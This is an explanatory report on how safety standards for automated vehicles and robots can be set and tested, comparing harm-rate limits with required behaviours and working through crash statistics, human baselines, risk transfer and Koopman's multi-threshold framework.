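# Required behaviour or harm rates: how to set and test safety standards for automated vehicles and robots

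## What is the difference between a required behaviour and a harm rate?

A safety standard for a machine that moves among people can limit how much harm the machine causes, or it can specify how the machine must act. A limit on harm is usually set as a maximum harm rate, which is the number of deaths, injuries or crashes divided by a measure of exposure, such as miles driven or hours worked. A behavioural requirement is a rule about what the machine must or must not do, and it applies whether or not breaking it hurts anyone. A speed limit is a behavioural requirement for human drivers, since driving at twice the limit down an empty street is illegal even if nobody is harmed.

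Automated vehicles and robots are examples of what engineers call embodied AI. *Embodied AI in Action* (Li, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from a congress of automotive engineers, defines it as AI that perceives, decides and acts through a physical device in the real world. Its examples include automated vehicles, robots that carry goods through warehouses, drones that inspect infrastructure and assistive robots in hospitals. Most of the evidence on safety standards comes from vehicles, because companies already run them among the public in large numbers. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that the robotaxi company Waymo was serving passengers in ten US cities by early 2026. Baidu had a similar service in Wuhan and other Chinese cities by then.

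### The driving task and its limits

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that carry out the whole driving task without a human driver. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles before sale, defines that task to include steering, accelerating and braking, watching the road, recognising and responding to objects, planning manoeuvres, and signalling to others. The task does not include choosing the destination or the timing of the trip.

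No current system does all this everywhere. The operational design domain is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which a system is designed to work, such as one city district in any light but not in snow. Under the EU rules, the manufacturer sets these limits and the vehicle must recognise when it is about to cross one. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, count this among the larger changes that automation brings. The system has to judge correctly, for example, when fog has become too thick, a decision the driver makes in an ordinary car.

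A vehicle must bring itself to a minimal risk condition when it reaches the edge of its domain or when a part it needs fails. The European Commission defines this condition as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash.

### Four kinds of requirement

The simplest kind of safety requirement is a limit on total harm. A footnote in the EU regulation suggests 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as an indicative criterion for bringing a system to market. That is one death in ten million hours or, at an average of 50 km/h, one in 500 million kilometres. The figure is not binding, and a manufacturer may use another measure if it can show that the system is free of unreasonable risk.

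A regulator can also limit harm within a group or situation by computing a separate rate for it, such as a rate for pedestrians or for junctions. This disaggregated harm rate can move in the opposite direction from the total. Koopman and Widen imagine a system that halves road deaths but doubles pedestrian deaths. If 100 people died before, 20 of them pedestrians, then 50 would die now, 40 of them pedestrians. The system would meet a limit of 100 total deaths but exceed a limit of 20 pedestrian deaths. Such shifts, known as risk transfer, are the main reason some authors want separate thresholds.

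The EU regulation sets required behaviours for automated driving systems. A system must comply with the traffic rules of the country it drives in. Where no specific traffic rule applies, the regulation limits horizontal acceleration to 2.4 m/s² for vehicles that carry standing passengers, with exceptions possible in emergencies. At speeds up to 60 km/h, the system must also avoid hitting a pedestrian who is in plain view and crossing at no more than 5 km/h. Although this last rule concerns a collision, it is a required behaviour because it applies on every occasion that fits its description, and one collision breaks it. A harm rate is averaged over many hours and tolerates some number of collisions.

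Finally, a regulator can require a development process without specifying a limit on harm or how the vehicle must behave. Manufacturers seeking EU approval must run a safety management system, which the authorities audit. Manufacturers must also have procedures for dealing with worn sensors and new traffic situations over the vehicle's lifetime. A sound process makes a safe vehicle more likely, but an auditor can approve every procedure without learning how the vehicle drives.

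One EU regulation thus contains three of the four kinds. It lacks a limit by group, because its indicative death rate is an aggregate with no separate figure for pedestrians or cyclists.

### One duty written three ways

The duty to stop for a school bus that is loading children shows how much depends on the wording. Suppose that the bus driver signals loading by swinging out a stop arm, a hinged stop sign on the side of the bus, and that the law obliges other traffic to wait until the arm folds back. A regulator could write this duty for automated vehicles in any of these forms:

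- As a harm rate: over a million encounters with loading school buses, the fleet injures no more children than human drivers would, which we can set at ten.
- As a situational requirement, meaning a behavioural requirement that applies only in a stated context: whenever a school bus has its stop arm out, the vehicle stops short of the bus and stays there until the arm folds back.
- As a failure requirement: if something blocks the camera that would see the stop arm, the vehicle detects the loss and treats every standing school bus as though its arm were out. If it can no longer recognise school buses at all, it ends the trip in a minimal risk condition.

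A vehicle needs the failure requirement because it may not have the information that the situational one depends on. A system that cannot detect the arm cannot apply the rule "stop when the arm is out", so it needs an instruction that depends on the state of its own equipment.

Now take three imaginary vehicles, with invented figures.

| Vehicle | Children injured per million encounters (limit: 10) | Stop arms ignored per million encounters (limit: 0) | Response to a blocked camera |
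|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 30,000 | Treats every standing school bus as loading |
| B | 15 | 0 | Treats every standing school bus as loading |
| C | 3 | 100 | Drives on as before |

Vehicle A drives slowly past a loading school bus when its software detects no child nearby. It breaks the rule against passing in 3% of encounters, but a regulator who looked only at injuries would approve it because it injures fewer children than human drivers do.

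Vehicle B stops for every stop arm, then pulls away as soon as the arm folds back, when a slow child is sometimes still in the road. It fully meets the situational requirement but fails the harm rate. It would probably also stay within a limit on total harm, because the fleet spends nearly all its time away from school buses, and five extra injuries per million school bus encounters would barely change its total.

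Vehicle C drives well until mud covers the camera, which happens in one encounter out of 10,000, and then it passes the bus without stopping. Its injury figures are still the best of the three. An examiner who tested it on a track with a clean lens would see it stop every time, so only the failure requirement identifies the defect directly.

Vehicle A closely resembles a real system. Koopman and Widen describe a US recall of a driving automation system that its maker had programmed to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph. They then suppose that a study found these rolling stops reduced rear-end collisions and improved safety on balance. They think people would probably still see the system as an unreasonable risk, because it automates a breach of traffic law. The maker would also be exposed to a negligence claim the first time a vehicle rolled through a stop sign and hit a pedestrian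 it had not detected. The school bus example is realistic too, since Koopman and Widen list a case in which a vehicle with its driving automation switched on struck and injured a child getting off a school bus.

### Two criteria for "safe enough"

Two general criteria underlie the different forms of requirement. One is positive risk balance, which requires that a machine cause no more harm overall than the humans it replaces. Applying it requires a human baseline, the harm rate of human drivers in comparable conditions. An ethics commission of the German transport ministry proposed the criterion in 2017 together with other restrictions, including a ban on choosing victims by personal characteristics when a crash is unavoidable. Koopman and Widen observe that the industry tends to adopt positive risk balance and leave out the other restrictions. They name Waymo and its then competitor Cruise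 as companies that made positive risk balance their main public measure of safety.

Absence of unreasonable risk is the criterion in vehicle standards and in US recalls. It requires that no risk remain that society would judge unacceptable in its context. A vehicle with low total risk can still fail this criterion, because a single pattern of behaviour can be unacceptable by itself. The US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, takes roughly this approach when it looks for a specific behaviour or design defect that it can link to a pattern of losses. According to Koopman and Widen, it has not historically weighed that defect against the vehicle's net effect on safety. Vehicle A could therefore have a positive risk balance and still face a recall.

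European law merges the two criteria. The European Commission defines unreasonable risk as an overall level of risk higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations, which is close to positive risk balance. Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* that this definition settles what counts as unreasonable without defining risk. They also quote UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, which uses a "competently and carefully driven" vehicle as the comparison. That is a harder test than comparison with the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. So a manufacturer and a regulator can agree that a vehicle must be free of unreasonable risk and still have quite different levels of safety in mind.

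### What the engineering standards cover

Three technical standards come up in almost every discussion of automated vehicle safety.

According to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), ISO 26262 gives guidelines for finding, classifying and addressing the hazards that arise when safety-related electrical or electronic systems malfunction. An example of such a malfunction is a stop-arm camera that fails because of a broken circuit.

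ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers systems that function inadequately even though nothing has broken. Its scope includes gaps in the specification and limits in what the technology can do, but excludes the faults that ISO 26262 covers. For example, it applies when a working camera's software cannot recognise a school bus's stop arm against a low sun, or when the design team never considered school buses.

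UL 4600 covers the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It applies to the whole vehicle and leaves the maker to define "safe" and defend that definition.

None of these standards is a driving test, meaning a fixed set of situations that an examiner puts to the vehicle and marks. Koopman and Widen say ISO 26262 is based on the assumption that a system will be safe if it perfectly carries out its design intent, so a vehicle designed to creep past school buses would not be malfunctioning when it did so. ISO 21448 deals more directly with driving, but it gives guidance on how a maker should design and validate the system. UL Standards & Engagement, which publishes UL 4600, states that the standard sets no pass/fail criteria for safety and does not cover road testing or acceptable levels of risk.

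Liu and colleagues object that all of these standards cover the vehicle and its components, when the public needs to know how the vehicle behaves towards the traffic around it. This seems slightly unfair to ISO 21448, whose scope includes driving behaviour. But they are right that a maker's conformity with a standard doesn't let outsiders directly observe the vehicle in traffic.

### Where the disagreement lies

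Hardly anyone defends a standard based only on a harm rate or only on prescribed behaviour. Koopman and Widen argue that net risk is not a sufficient measure of safety, but they include positive risk balance among the constraints a safety case might have to satisfy. Liu and colleagues want behaviour tests modelled on the human driving licence, followed by an estimate of the crash rate in simulated traffic. According to a summary by the law firm Shoosmiths, the UN's 2026 regulation on automated driving requires both the safety level of a competent and careful driver and the absence of unreasonable risk.

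The panel that Li and colleagues report on warned regulators against rigid enforcement, since a driver may have to cross a double yellow line to avoid a hazard. It asked instead for a transparent hierarchy of principles showing when safety overrides the traffic code. This hierarchy is also a behavioural requirement, though a more complicated one.

Whoever sets the standard therefore has to decide what each kind of requirement should do, including what evidence justifies allowing a vehicle on the road and what evidence justifies removing it. They also have to decide what happens to vehicle A, which injures fewer children than human drivers do but fails to stop for 30,000 stop arms.

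## How much can a harm rate show, and how soon?

Suppose the maker of vehicle A asks a regulator to approve it based on its injury figures. The regulator first has to know how much driving is needed for reliable figures, which depends mostly on how rare the harm is. A large fleet has enough injury crashes to give a usable rate within weeks. But deaths are so rare that no operator has yet shown that its vehicles cause fewer of them than human drivers do.

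### What a record without deaths can prove

Statisticians usually model crashes as a Poisson process, which assumes that they happen independently and at a constant average rate. If that rate is λ per mile, the chance of driving N miles without a crash is e^(−λN). For example, a fleet that averages one death every 100 million miles has a 37% chance of covering its first 100 million miles without a death.

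A record with no deaths is therefore compatible with many true rates. The usual convention is to rule out any rate that would have given the fleet less than a 5% chance of that record. Setting e^(−λN) equal to 0.05 gives λN = ln 20, which is about 3. So after N miles without a death, we can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/N deaths per mile.

A fleet must drive about three times the average distance between deaths in human driving, without a single death, to show that it is no worse than human drivers. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated this distance as 275 million miles, based on the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The safer human drivers are, the further the fleet must drive. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, give more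 recent figures of one death per 74 million miles in the US and one per 192 million in the UK, which would require about 220 million and 575 million miles respectively.

In 2016 these distances seemed impractical. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 vehicles driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles, and Google's 55 test cars had driven 1.3 million. Waymo, the successor to Google's project, had reported 170.7 million driverless miles by the end of 2025, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Waymo's reported total was 271.3 million by the end of June 2026, about 100 million more in six months. But it drove those miles while running a public service, so Kalra and Paddock's main conclusion, that developers can't prove safety by test-driving before release, still holds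 for deaths.

The figure of 275 million miles also applies only if nobody dies. One death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 580 million. Even a very good fleet will often need more than 275 million miles, since a fleet with half the human death rate has only a 22% chance of driving that far without a death.

### Why a small improvement takes billions of miles

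Showing that a fleet is modestly better than human drivers is much harder than showing that it is no worse. Kalra and Paddock considered a fleet whose true death rate is 20% below the human one. Over 5 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 54 deaths at the 2013 rate and the fleet about 43. Counts of rare events vary by roughly their square root, so a fleet that averages 43 could easily record 37 or 50. The expected gap of 11 deaths is only just large enough to be statistically significant, so a fleet that really was 20% safer would still fail the test half the time. Kalra and Paddock calculated that the fleet would need to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of passing.

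Their formula for the distance is

n = λ_f × [(1.645 + 0.842) / (λ_h − λ_f)]²

where λ_h is the human rate, λ_f is the fleet's rate, and the two numbers correspond to 95% confidence and an 80% chance of passing. Because the formula squares the difference between the rates, halving the improvement roughly quadruples the distance. For a 5% improvement the answer is 215 billion miles.

A large improvement takes far less driving to prove than a small one. If a fleet's true death rate were 80% below the human rate, there would be about an 87% chance of showing that it was lower within 580 million miles. It also takes less driving to prove an improvement in more common kinds of harm. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet would need 161 million miles to establish a 20% improvement in reported injuries, which occurred at a rate of 77 per 100 million miles.

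### What the fleets have recorded so far

Waymo publishes the longest record of driverless mileage. It counts every crash in which another vehicle or person touches one of its moving or waiting vehicles, but not its properly parked ones, regardless of who was at fault. It compares the total with the number of crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The figures to June 2026 were as follows.

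| Crashes with | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |

The counts follow from Waymo's published differences and percentages. The intervals come from a Poisson calculation that uses those counts and treats the human rate as exact, so the real uncertainty is greater.

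Waymo's peer-reviewed analyses cover less driving but reach similar conclusions. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) found significantly lower rates for all three outcomes over 56.7 million miles. The largest difference was in collisions between vehicles at junctions, where Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes, with an interval of 87% to 99%. Waymo's current figure for those crashes, based on nearly five times the mileage, is still 96%.

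An outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, a preprint, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the crash reports and kept only the incidents that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They counted 64 such crashes over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, a rate 68% below the human rate (interval 60% to 75%). For crashes with a known injury, the reduction was 81%, almost the same as Waymo's own figure, although they built their comparison quite differently. They relied on Waymo for the mileage.

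The rates for particular groups of road users were much less certain. Three crashes with cyclists gave Waymo a rate 19% above that of human drivers, but the interval ran from 0.38 to 3.7 times the human rate. With five times the mileage, Waymo now reports nine cyclist injury crashes where human drivers would have had 65. A regulator that sets a separate limit for each group will have to wait longer to learn whether each limit is met.

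It is not yet clear whether automated vehicles reduce deaths. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in their period, but human drivers would have been involved in only about one over the same distance. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have had a one-in-three chance of having none. Waymo says it has not driven enough to detect a statistically significant difference in deaths, and it does not report them separately. At the human rate that Teoh and colleagues used, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over 271 million miles. A fleet would have to be in no more than one over that distance to show a significant reduction. Waymo may therefore be fairly close to having driven enough to show one, if its true rate of fatal crashes is low enough.

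The fall in serious injuries makes a fall in deaths likely. Koopman and Widen are cautious about this inference because nobody yet knows how accurately less severe crashes predict fatal ones for a computer driver.

Other operators have published much less. A US federal order requires companies to report crashes of automated vehicles but not the miles they drive. Teoh and colleagues identified 41 driverless crashes by Cruise that a reasonable person might have reported, but could not calculate a crash rate from them.

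*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the mix of crashes because the mileage needed to calculate crash rates is missing. Jang used a language model to sort the reports from every US operator into the categories used in a national sample of police-reported crashes. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was less than half as large for driverless vehicles as for human drivers, and the share of single-vehicle crashes was also smaller. In the more severe rear-end crashes, the automated vehicle was hit about eight times for every time it hit another vehicle. These findings are useful for understanding how the vehicles drive, but a fleet with this mix of crashes could still crash ten times as often as people do.

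Tesla's robotaxi record is short and hard to interpret. TechSpot reported nine crashes in Austin over roughly 500,000 miles between July and November 2025, or one every 55,000 miles. Bloomberg Law's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026) gave a later total. TechSpot compared its figure with one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles for US drivers, which is unfair to Tesla on two counts:

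- Operators have to report crashes that most drivers would never mention to the police. Teoh and colleagues judged only 22% of the reports in their sample to be possibly worth a police report. At that share Tesla would have had two comparable crashes, or one every 250,000 miles. The true share is probably higher, because the regulator raised the reporting threshold in June 2025.
- The human figure appears to count crashes, when it should count vehicles in crashes. Most collisions involve two vehicles, and both contribute miles to the total. On the national numbers that Waymo cites, the average vehicle is in a police-reported crash about every 300,000 miles.

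Tesla's robotaxis also started service with human safety monitors on board, so their record reflects the monitors as well as the software. The record contains no evidence that the cars are safer than human drivers, but it doesn't establish that they are many times worse.

None of these studies covers Baidu's vehicles in Wuhan or the other Chinese fleets, and US data cannot substitute for data on those fleets.

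### Building the human baseline

A reduction is a ratio, so an error in the human baseline matters as much as an error in the machine's record. Waymo estimates its human baseline with a method its researchers, Scanlon and colleagues, published in 2024. They start with police crash records from the counties where Waymo operates, keep only passenger vehicles on the types of road Waymo uses, and count the vehicles involved in crashes of each severity. They then divide each count by official estimates of the miles those vehicles drove. Finally, Waymo reweights the result towards the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most.

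**Roads.** By this method, human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Koopman and Widen point out that Pennsylvania's death rate per mile is about five times as high on the most dangerous types of road as on the safest. The overall human injury rate is 5.6 times Waymo's, so comparing the two on different types of road could produce or conceal most of an advantage that size.

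Even careful researchers can arrive at very different estimates of the human crash rate. Teoh and colleagues put the rate in San Francisco at 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, about a fifth of Waymo's estimate. They used the whole urban area and made no correction for unreported crashes. But they also left out Waymo's more trivial crashes, which lowered its rate, and they still estimated a 76% reduction in the city, compared with Waymo's estimate of 90%. Each baseline is usable with its own way of counting the machine's crashes, but combining one baseline with the other's count would give a badly wrong result.

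**Unreported crashes.** Waymo uses a government estimate that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. It therefore divides the recorded human crash rate by 0.68, which raises the rate by 47%. Without this correction, Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes would shrink to about 74%. The airbag comparison also shows an 82% reduction and does not use the correction, so the finding does not depend on the correction.

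**Impaired drivers.** Teoh and colleagues consider it legitimate to include drunk and distracted drivers in the baseline, since that is how people drive, but note that this does not show how well a person could drive. Including impaired drivers matters most for death rates. In the figures that Kalra and Paddock cite, alcohol was a factor in 41% of US fatal crashes. If we removed all of those crashes and assumed that drunk drivers cover few of the miles, the death rate would fall to about 59% of its former value. The distance a fleet has to drive without a death would rise from 275 million miles to about 465 million. Waymo says it cannot calculate a crash rate for unimpaired drivers, because nobody records how many miles they drive.

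**Empty vehicles.** A human-driven car always has someone in it who can get hurt, while a robotaxi often drives empty. In the crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, 48% of Waymo's vehicles had no occupants. Jang found that 28% of the more severe crashes led to an injury for driverless vehicles, compared with 66% for human-driven ones. Among occupied driverless vehicles the figure was 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap.

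This biases the injury comparison, but it cannot explain most of Waymo's advantage, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car and airbag crashes have fallen by just as much. Exposing fewer people to crashes is also arguably a benefit in itself, provided that robotaxis do not add much traffic.

Tesla's claims for Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system that a human driver must supervise, show how much a poor baseline can distort a safety comparison. Two US senators criticised Tesla's method in a letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026), drawing on a Reuters investigation. They said Tesla had compared its own crashes in which an airbag deployed with national figures for crashes in which a vehicle needed towing, which include many milder ones. They said it had also compared its cars with the whole US fleet, which is much older. According to Electrek's *Tesla’s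 own AI trainers don’t trust ‘Full Self-Driving’ or its safety stats*, Reuters found that Tesla's method inflated its safety figures threefold.

### When new safety equipment hides a worse driver

Differences in vehicle age can make a harmful driving system look beneficial. Suppose average cars have 100 crashes over some distance, while new cars with automatic emergency braking and other modern equipment have 60 when people drive them. The maker then adds an automated driving feature, and crashes in the new cars rise to 67 over the same distance. The maker can truthfully advertise 33% fewer crashes than the average car, even though switching the feature on makes a crash more likely.

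Koopman and Widen call it a risk subsidy when a car's safety equipment offsets the extra risk that its automation adds. They cite Goodall's 2023 analysis of early adopters of an automation feature that needs human supervision. After adjustment, the estimated crash rate was 11% higher with the feature on than with it off. The same cars were still said to be much safer than the US fleet as a whole.

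Goodall's comparison works because both sides use the same kind of car. Robotaxis have no ordinary owners who drive them by hand, so the nearest substitute is a baseline of new cars. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re built one from insurance claims for model years 2018 to 2021. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* reports that, over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than the general driving population. It had 86% and 90% fewer than the new cars.

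These figures imply that new cars had roughly 15% to 20% fewer claims than the average car. A difference of that size could hide a driver who is 10% worse. But Waymo had only a seventh to a tenth as many claims as the new cars, so this difference can explain very little of its record. If a developer reports only a modest advantage for its system, a regulator should insist on the comparison with new cars before believing it.

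### Does past mileage predict future harm?

The Poisson calculation assumes that the rate stays constant and that crashes are independent. For a fleet of computer drivers both assumptions are doubtful.

Software changes are the most obvious problem. Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, argues that each software update, change of equipment or expansion into new areas can make past data less predictive. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, add that repeating full road testing before every update would probably be unaffordable. Waymo mostly pools the miles from all its releases, reasoning that splitting them would leave too little data for each release.

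At Waymo's pace in early 2026, one release would have to run for about 16 months to collect 275 million miles, so measuring a death rate for a single release is hardly practical. Injury crashes would reveal a problem much sooner. If an update doubled Waymo's injury rate from 0.67 to 1.34 crashes per million miles, about 15 million miles would usually be enough to detect the change. The fleet drives that far in four weeks and would have about ten extra injury crashes in that time. A regulator that relies on harm rates should therefore ask for recent figures as well as the total, since a bad month may barely change the overall rate across 271 million miles.

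A fleet's early crash rate in a new city can also mislead, because it rests on few crashes. In the data that Teoh and colleagues used, Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 3% above the human rate, based on only two crashes. After 21 million miles in the city, Waymo reports 84% fewer injury crashes there than human drivers would have. Small samples can also make a fleet look safer than it is. Waymo (2026) announced that its reductions in injury and airbag crashes in Atlanta had become statistically significant after 5.4 million miles. Over that distance, it expected human drivers to have only 1.2 serious-injury crashes. Waymo has so far recorded none in Atlanta, which appears as a 100% reduction, but a fleet no safer than human drivers would have about a 15% chance of the same result over the 8.6 million miles driven to date.

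Test data can also miss rare situations. Koopman and Wagner note that a substantial share of the types of event that each happen on average once in 100 million miles will be missing from 100 million miles of data. By the Poisson formula, that share is 37%, and for 10 million miles of road testing it is 90%. If there are many such types, a deployed fleet will keep meeting events that its developers have never seen.

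The assumption of independence fails when one fault affects many vehicles at once. Human drivers make mistakes separately, but every car in a fleet may run the same software. Koopman and Widen mention a defective update that causes a cluster of severe crashes before the operator can withdraw it, and a power cut that disables traffic signals across a city.

Suppose that in any year there is a 1% chance of a faulty update that would kill 500 people. This adds an average of five deaths a year, but in 99 years out of 100 the record will show none of them, however far the fleet drives. Experience with this kind of risk should therefore be measured by the number of separate occasions on which such a fault could have appeared, not by mileage. The rule of three applies to these occasions too, so after 50 updates without a disaster, we can be 95% confident only that the chance of one is below about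 6% per update. Tracking harm rates cannot lower that limit quickly, so protection has to come from other measures, such as releasing each update to a few vehicles first.

### Harm that nobody foresaw

A harm rate has one great advantage over any list of required behaviours, because it includes harm from hazards that nobody thought of in advance. The school bus rule did not cover a slow child still in the road, but even so, the children whom vehicle B injured counted towards its harm rate.

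The rate also includes crashes that result from other people's reactions to the machine. Waymo's total, for example, includes cases in which someone runs into one of its vehicles after it stops unexpectedly. Waymo's advantage over human drivers is among its smallest in front-to-rear collisions, with 88 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 169. In most of the two-vehicle rear-end crashes that Teoh and colleagues examined, the other vehicle hit the Waymo. An engineer cannot tell from the rate alone whether the braking was at fault, but can use it to decide which types of crash to investigate.

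Harm rates depend on someone recording the harm and connecting it with the vehicle. If a stationary robotaxi holds up an ambulance and the patient dies, the death will not appear in any count of crashes. The two senators therefore want US operators to report their mileage and any interference with emergency vehicles, even when there is no crash.

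## Why might a lower harm rate not be enough?

Koopman and Widen argue that a fleet is not acceptably safe just because it kills fewer people per mile than human drivers do. In their view, a vehicle has to meet several thresholds at once, and doing better than required on one does not make up for falling short on another. For example, a manufacturer that halved road deaths would not be entitled to let its vehicles run red lights.

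### Eight thresholds

Koopman and Widen's 2024 list had six criteria. Koopman set out a longer one in 2026:

| Threshold | What it requires | Type of requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Positive risk balance | No more harm overall than comparable human-driven vehicles cause | Harm rate |
| No risk transfer | No substantive increase in risk to any identifiable group of road users | Disaggregated harm rate |
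| Net transport risk | No increase in transport harm per head of population | Harm rate |
| Absence of unreasonable risk | No unresolved defect of the kind that leads to a recall | Pattern of behaviour or harm |
| Defensive driving | Avoids crashes as well as a competent commercial driver would | Behaviour |
| Road rules | Obeys them unless a reasonable driver would have good cause not to | Behaviour |
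| Non-negligence | Does nothing that could cost a human driver their licence | Behaviour |
| Standards | Conforms to the industry's safety and security standards | Mostly process |

The 2024 list also covered ethics and equity, such as whether companies test immature prototypes in poor neighbourhoods.

Three of Koopman's eight thresholds are harm rates, so he would not replace statistics with rules of conduct. These rates can conflict with each other. If a fleet causes 20% fewer deaths per mile but cheap rides lead people to travel 30% more, deaths per person rise by 4%. One reader of Koopman's essay replied that the new trips also benefit the people who make them, and that society accepts some deaths in exchange for mobility when it allows fast motorway driving.

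The idea of separate thresholds comes from the economist Herbert Simon, who coined the word "satisficing" for choosing an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best one. Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), considered choices with several pay-offs, V₁, V₂ and so on, such as the salary, climate and prestige of a job. An option is satisfactory if

Vᵢ ≥ kᵢ for every i,

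where kᵢ is the lowest acceptable level of pay-off i. Under a weighted sum of the pay-offs, a high enough salary could make up for any climate. Under Simon's rule it cannot. Simon also applied the rule to group decisions, with one pay-off for each member. This is close to Koopman's use of it, since Koopman wants everyone whom the vehicles affect to have a say in the thresholds.

Simon's reason for the rule was that people usually have no weights for combining their aims. Koopman makes the stronger claim that combining them would be wrong even with good weights. Simon also pointed out that every option might fail under the rule, and suggested that people who find nothing satisfactory respond by lowering their standards. If no vehicle met all eight thresholds, a regulator would have to lower them or keep every vehicle off the road.

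The framework also limits what critics can demand. Once a vehicle meets every threshold, Koopman sees no reason to delay it in the hope of something better.

### Moving harm onto other people

Koopman illustrates risk transfer by imagining that wealthy robotaxi passengers never die on the road but pedestrians die three times as often. US pedestrian deaths would rise from 7,522, the 2022 figure, to about 22,600. If nobody else died, total road deaths would still fall by more than two-fifths from today's roughly 40,000. But people who could not afford the service would bear all the remaining risk and receive few of the benefits.

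The German transport ministry's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) ruled that the people who create a traffic risk must not sacrifice those who have no part in it. That rule applies to unavoidable accidents, so it restricts what a vehicle may do in a single emergency. For the pattern of harm over a year, the Commission required a positive balance of risks overall and asked designers to minimise the risk to vulnerable road users, but it did not require every group to be at least as safe as before.

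*Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020), written by an expert group advising the European Commission, recommends that no category of road user should face more risk from automated vehicles than from conventional driving. This applies to each new model and update, so a company cannot use a good average to justify one bad release. Nor can it offset extra injuries with cleaner air or less congestion.

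The group also wanted automated vehicles to reduce existing inequalities. Suppose cyclists account for a larger share of road deaths than of time spent on the road. A regulator could then require vehicles to slow down near cyclists or give them more space, as long as harm to other groups did not rise above its present level. This goes beyond Koopman's threshold, which only forbids making any group worse off.

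Harm statistics accumulate too slowly to show that an update has made no group worse off. Bonnefon and colleagues therefore also ask for data on near-collisions and on individual functions, such as recognising traffic lights.

Testing more groups also makes false alarms more likely. Suppose a regulator tests ten groups, and each test has a 5% chance of wrongly finding an increase in risk. If the tests are independent, a fleet as safe as human drivers for every group has about a 40% chance of failing at least one. Koopman and Widen's examples of groups that might need protection include road workers, children, elderly people, cyclists, people with impaired senses and people with darker skin. A regulator should choose its groups before it sees the data, because anyone who divides the public finely enough will find some group that did worse by chance.

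### Harm with a cause that someone can remove

Koopman uses the term "risk hot spot" for a set of incidents with something in common, such as vehicles that drive into floodwater or fail to slow down near playgrounds. Koopman and Widen describe a real case in which vehicles using one driving automation system kept hitting emergency vehicles. There were at least 14 crashes, with 15 injuries and one death, before the regulator's investigation led to a recall.

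When companies advertise that computers never drive drunk or distracted, they single out two avoidable causes of human crashes. Koopman thinks the public will also judge computer drivers by whether their crashes were avoidable.

Someone who cared only about the total number of deaths would also want the fault behind a hot spot fixed, since fixing it lowers the total. The disagreement is about what should happen until the fix arrives. Koopman and Widen cite a 2017 RAND report by Kalra and Groves that popularised the idea of deploying automated vehicles once they are 10% better than human drivers, because more people would die during the wait for near-perfect ones. If a fleet prevents 30,000 deaths a year, taking all of it off the road for a month would lead to about 2,500 more deaths, which could easily exceed the harm from the fault.

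A regulator can often avoid this choice by restricting the vehicles only where the fault matters. For example, it could keep them out of school zones until the maker shows that they can drive safely there. This preserves most of the benefit and gives the maker a strong reason to fix the fault quickly.

Total harm still needs to be measured, even when investigators look for hot spots. Koopman imagines a city in which every car drives as well as an average 18-year-old. The cars would miss subtle hazards and rely too much on quick reactions, but an investigator might find no defect that would justify a recall. The city's roads could become more dangerous even if no vehicle failed the test of unreasonable risk, and only the overall harm rate would show the change.

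### Judging the act and not the record

Koopman and Widen consider an automated car that runs a red light and kills a pedestrian on a marked crossing while its owner sleeps in a reclined seat, as the maker's advertising encourages. A human driver who did this without an excuse would probably be found negligent, because US courts generally treat an unexcused breach of traffic law as negligence in itself. The driver's record might affect the penalty but not the finding. As Koopman and Widen write, "someone who saves 1000 lives does not get a coupon for one free homicide". They want the same negligence standard to apply to computer drivers, with the manufacturer as the responsible party.

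This describes the law correctly, but it supports an approval threshold less strongly than it first appears. Negligence law determines who is liable for harm that has already happened. Governments license millions of people to drive, knowing that some will be negligent, and courts deal with the results. A regulator could likewise approve a fleet for its low harm rate and leave the maker to pay for every negligent crash.

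The German commission also compared collision avoidance systems with airbags. If an airbag inflates improperly and kills someone, the death is still a wrong, but the manufacturer is not liable if it did everything that people could reasonably expect to reduce the risk.

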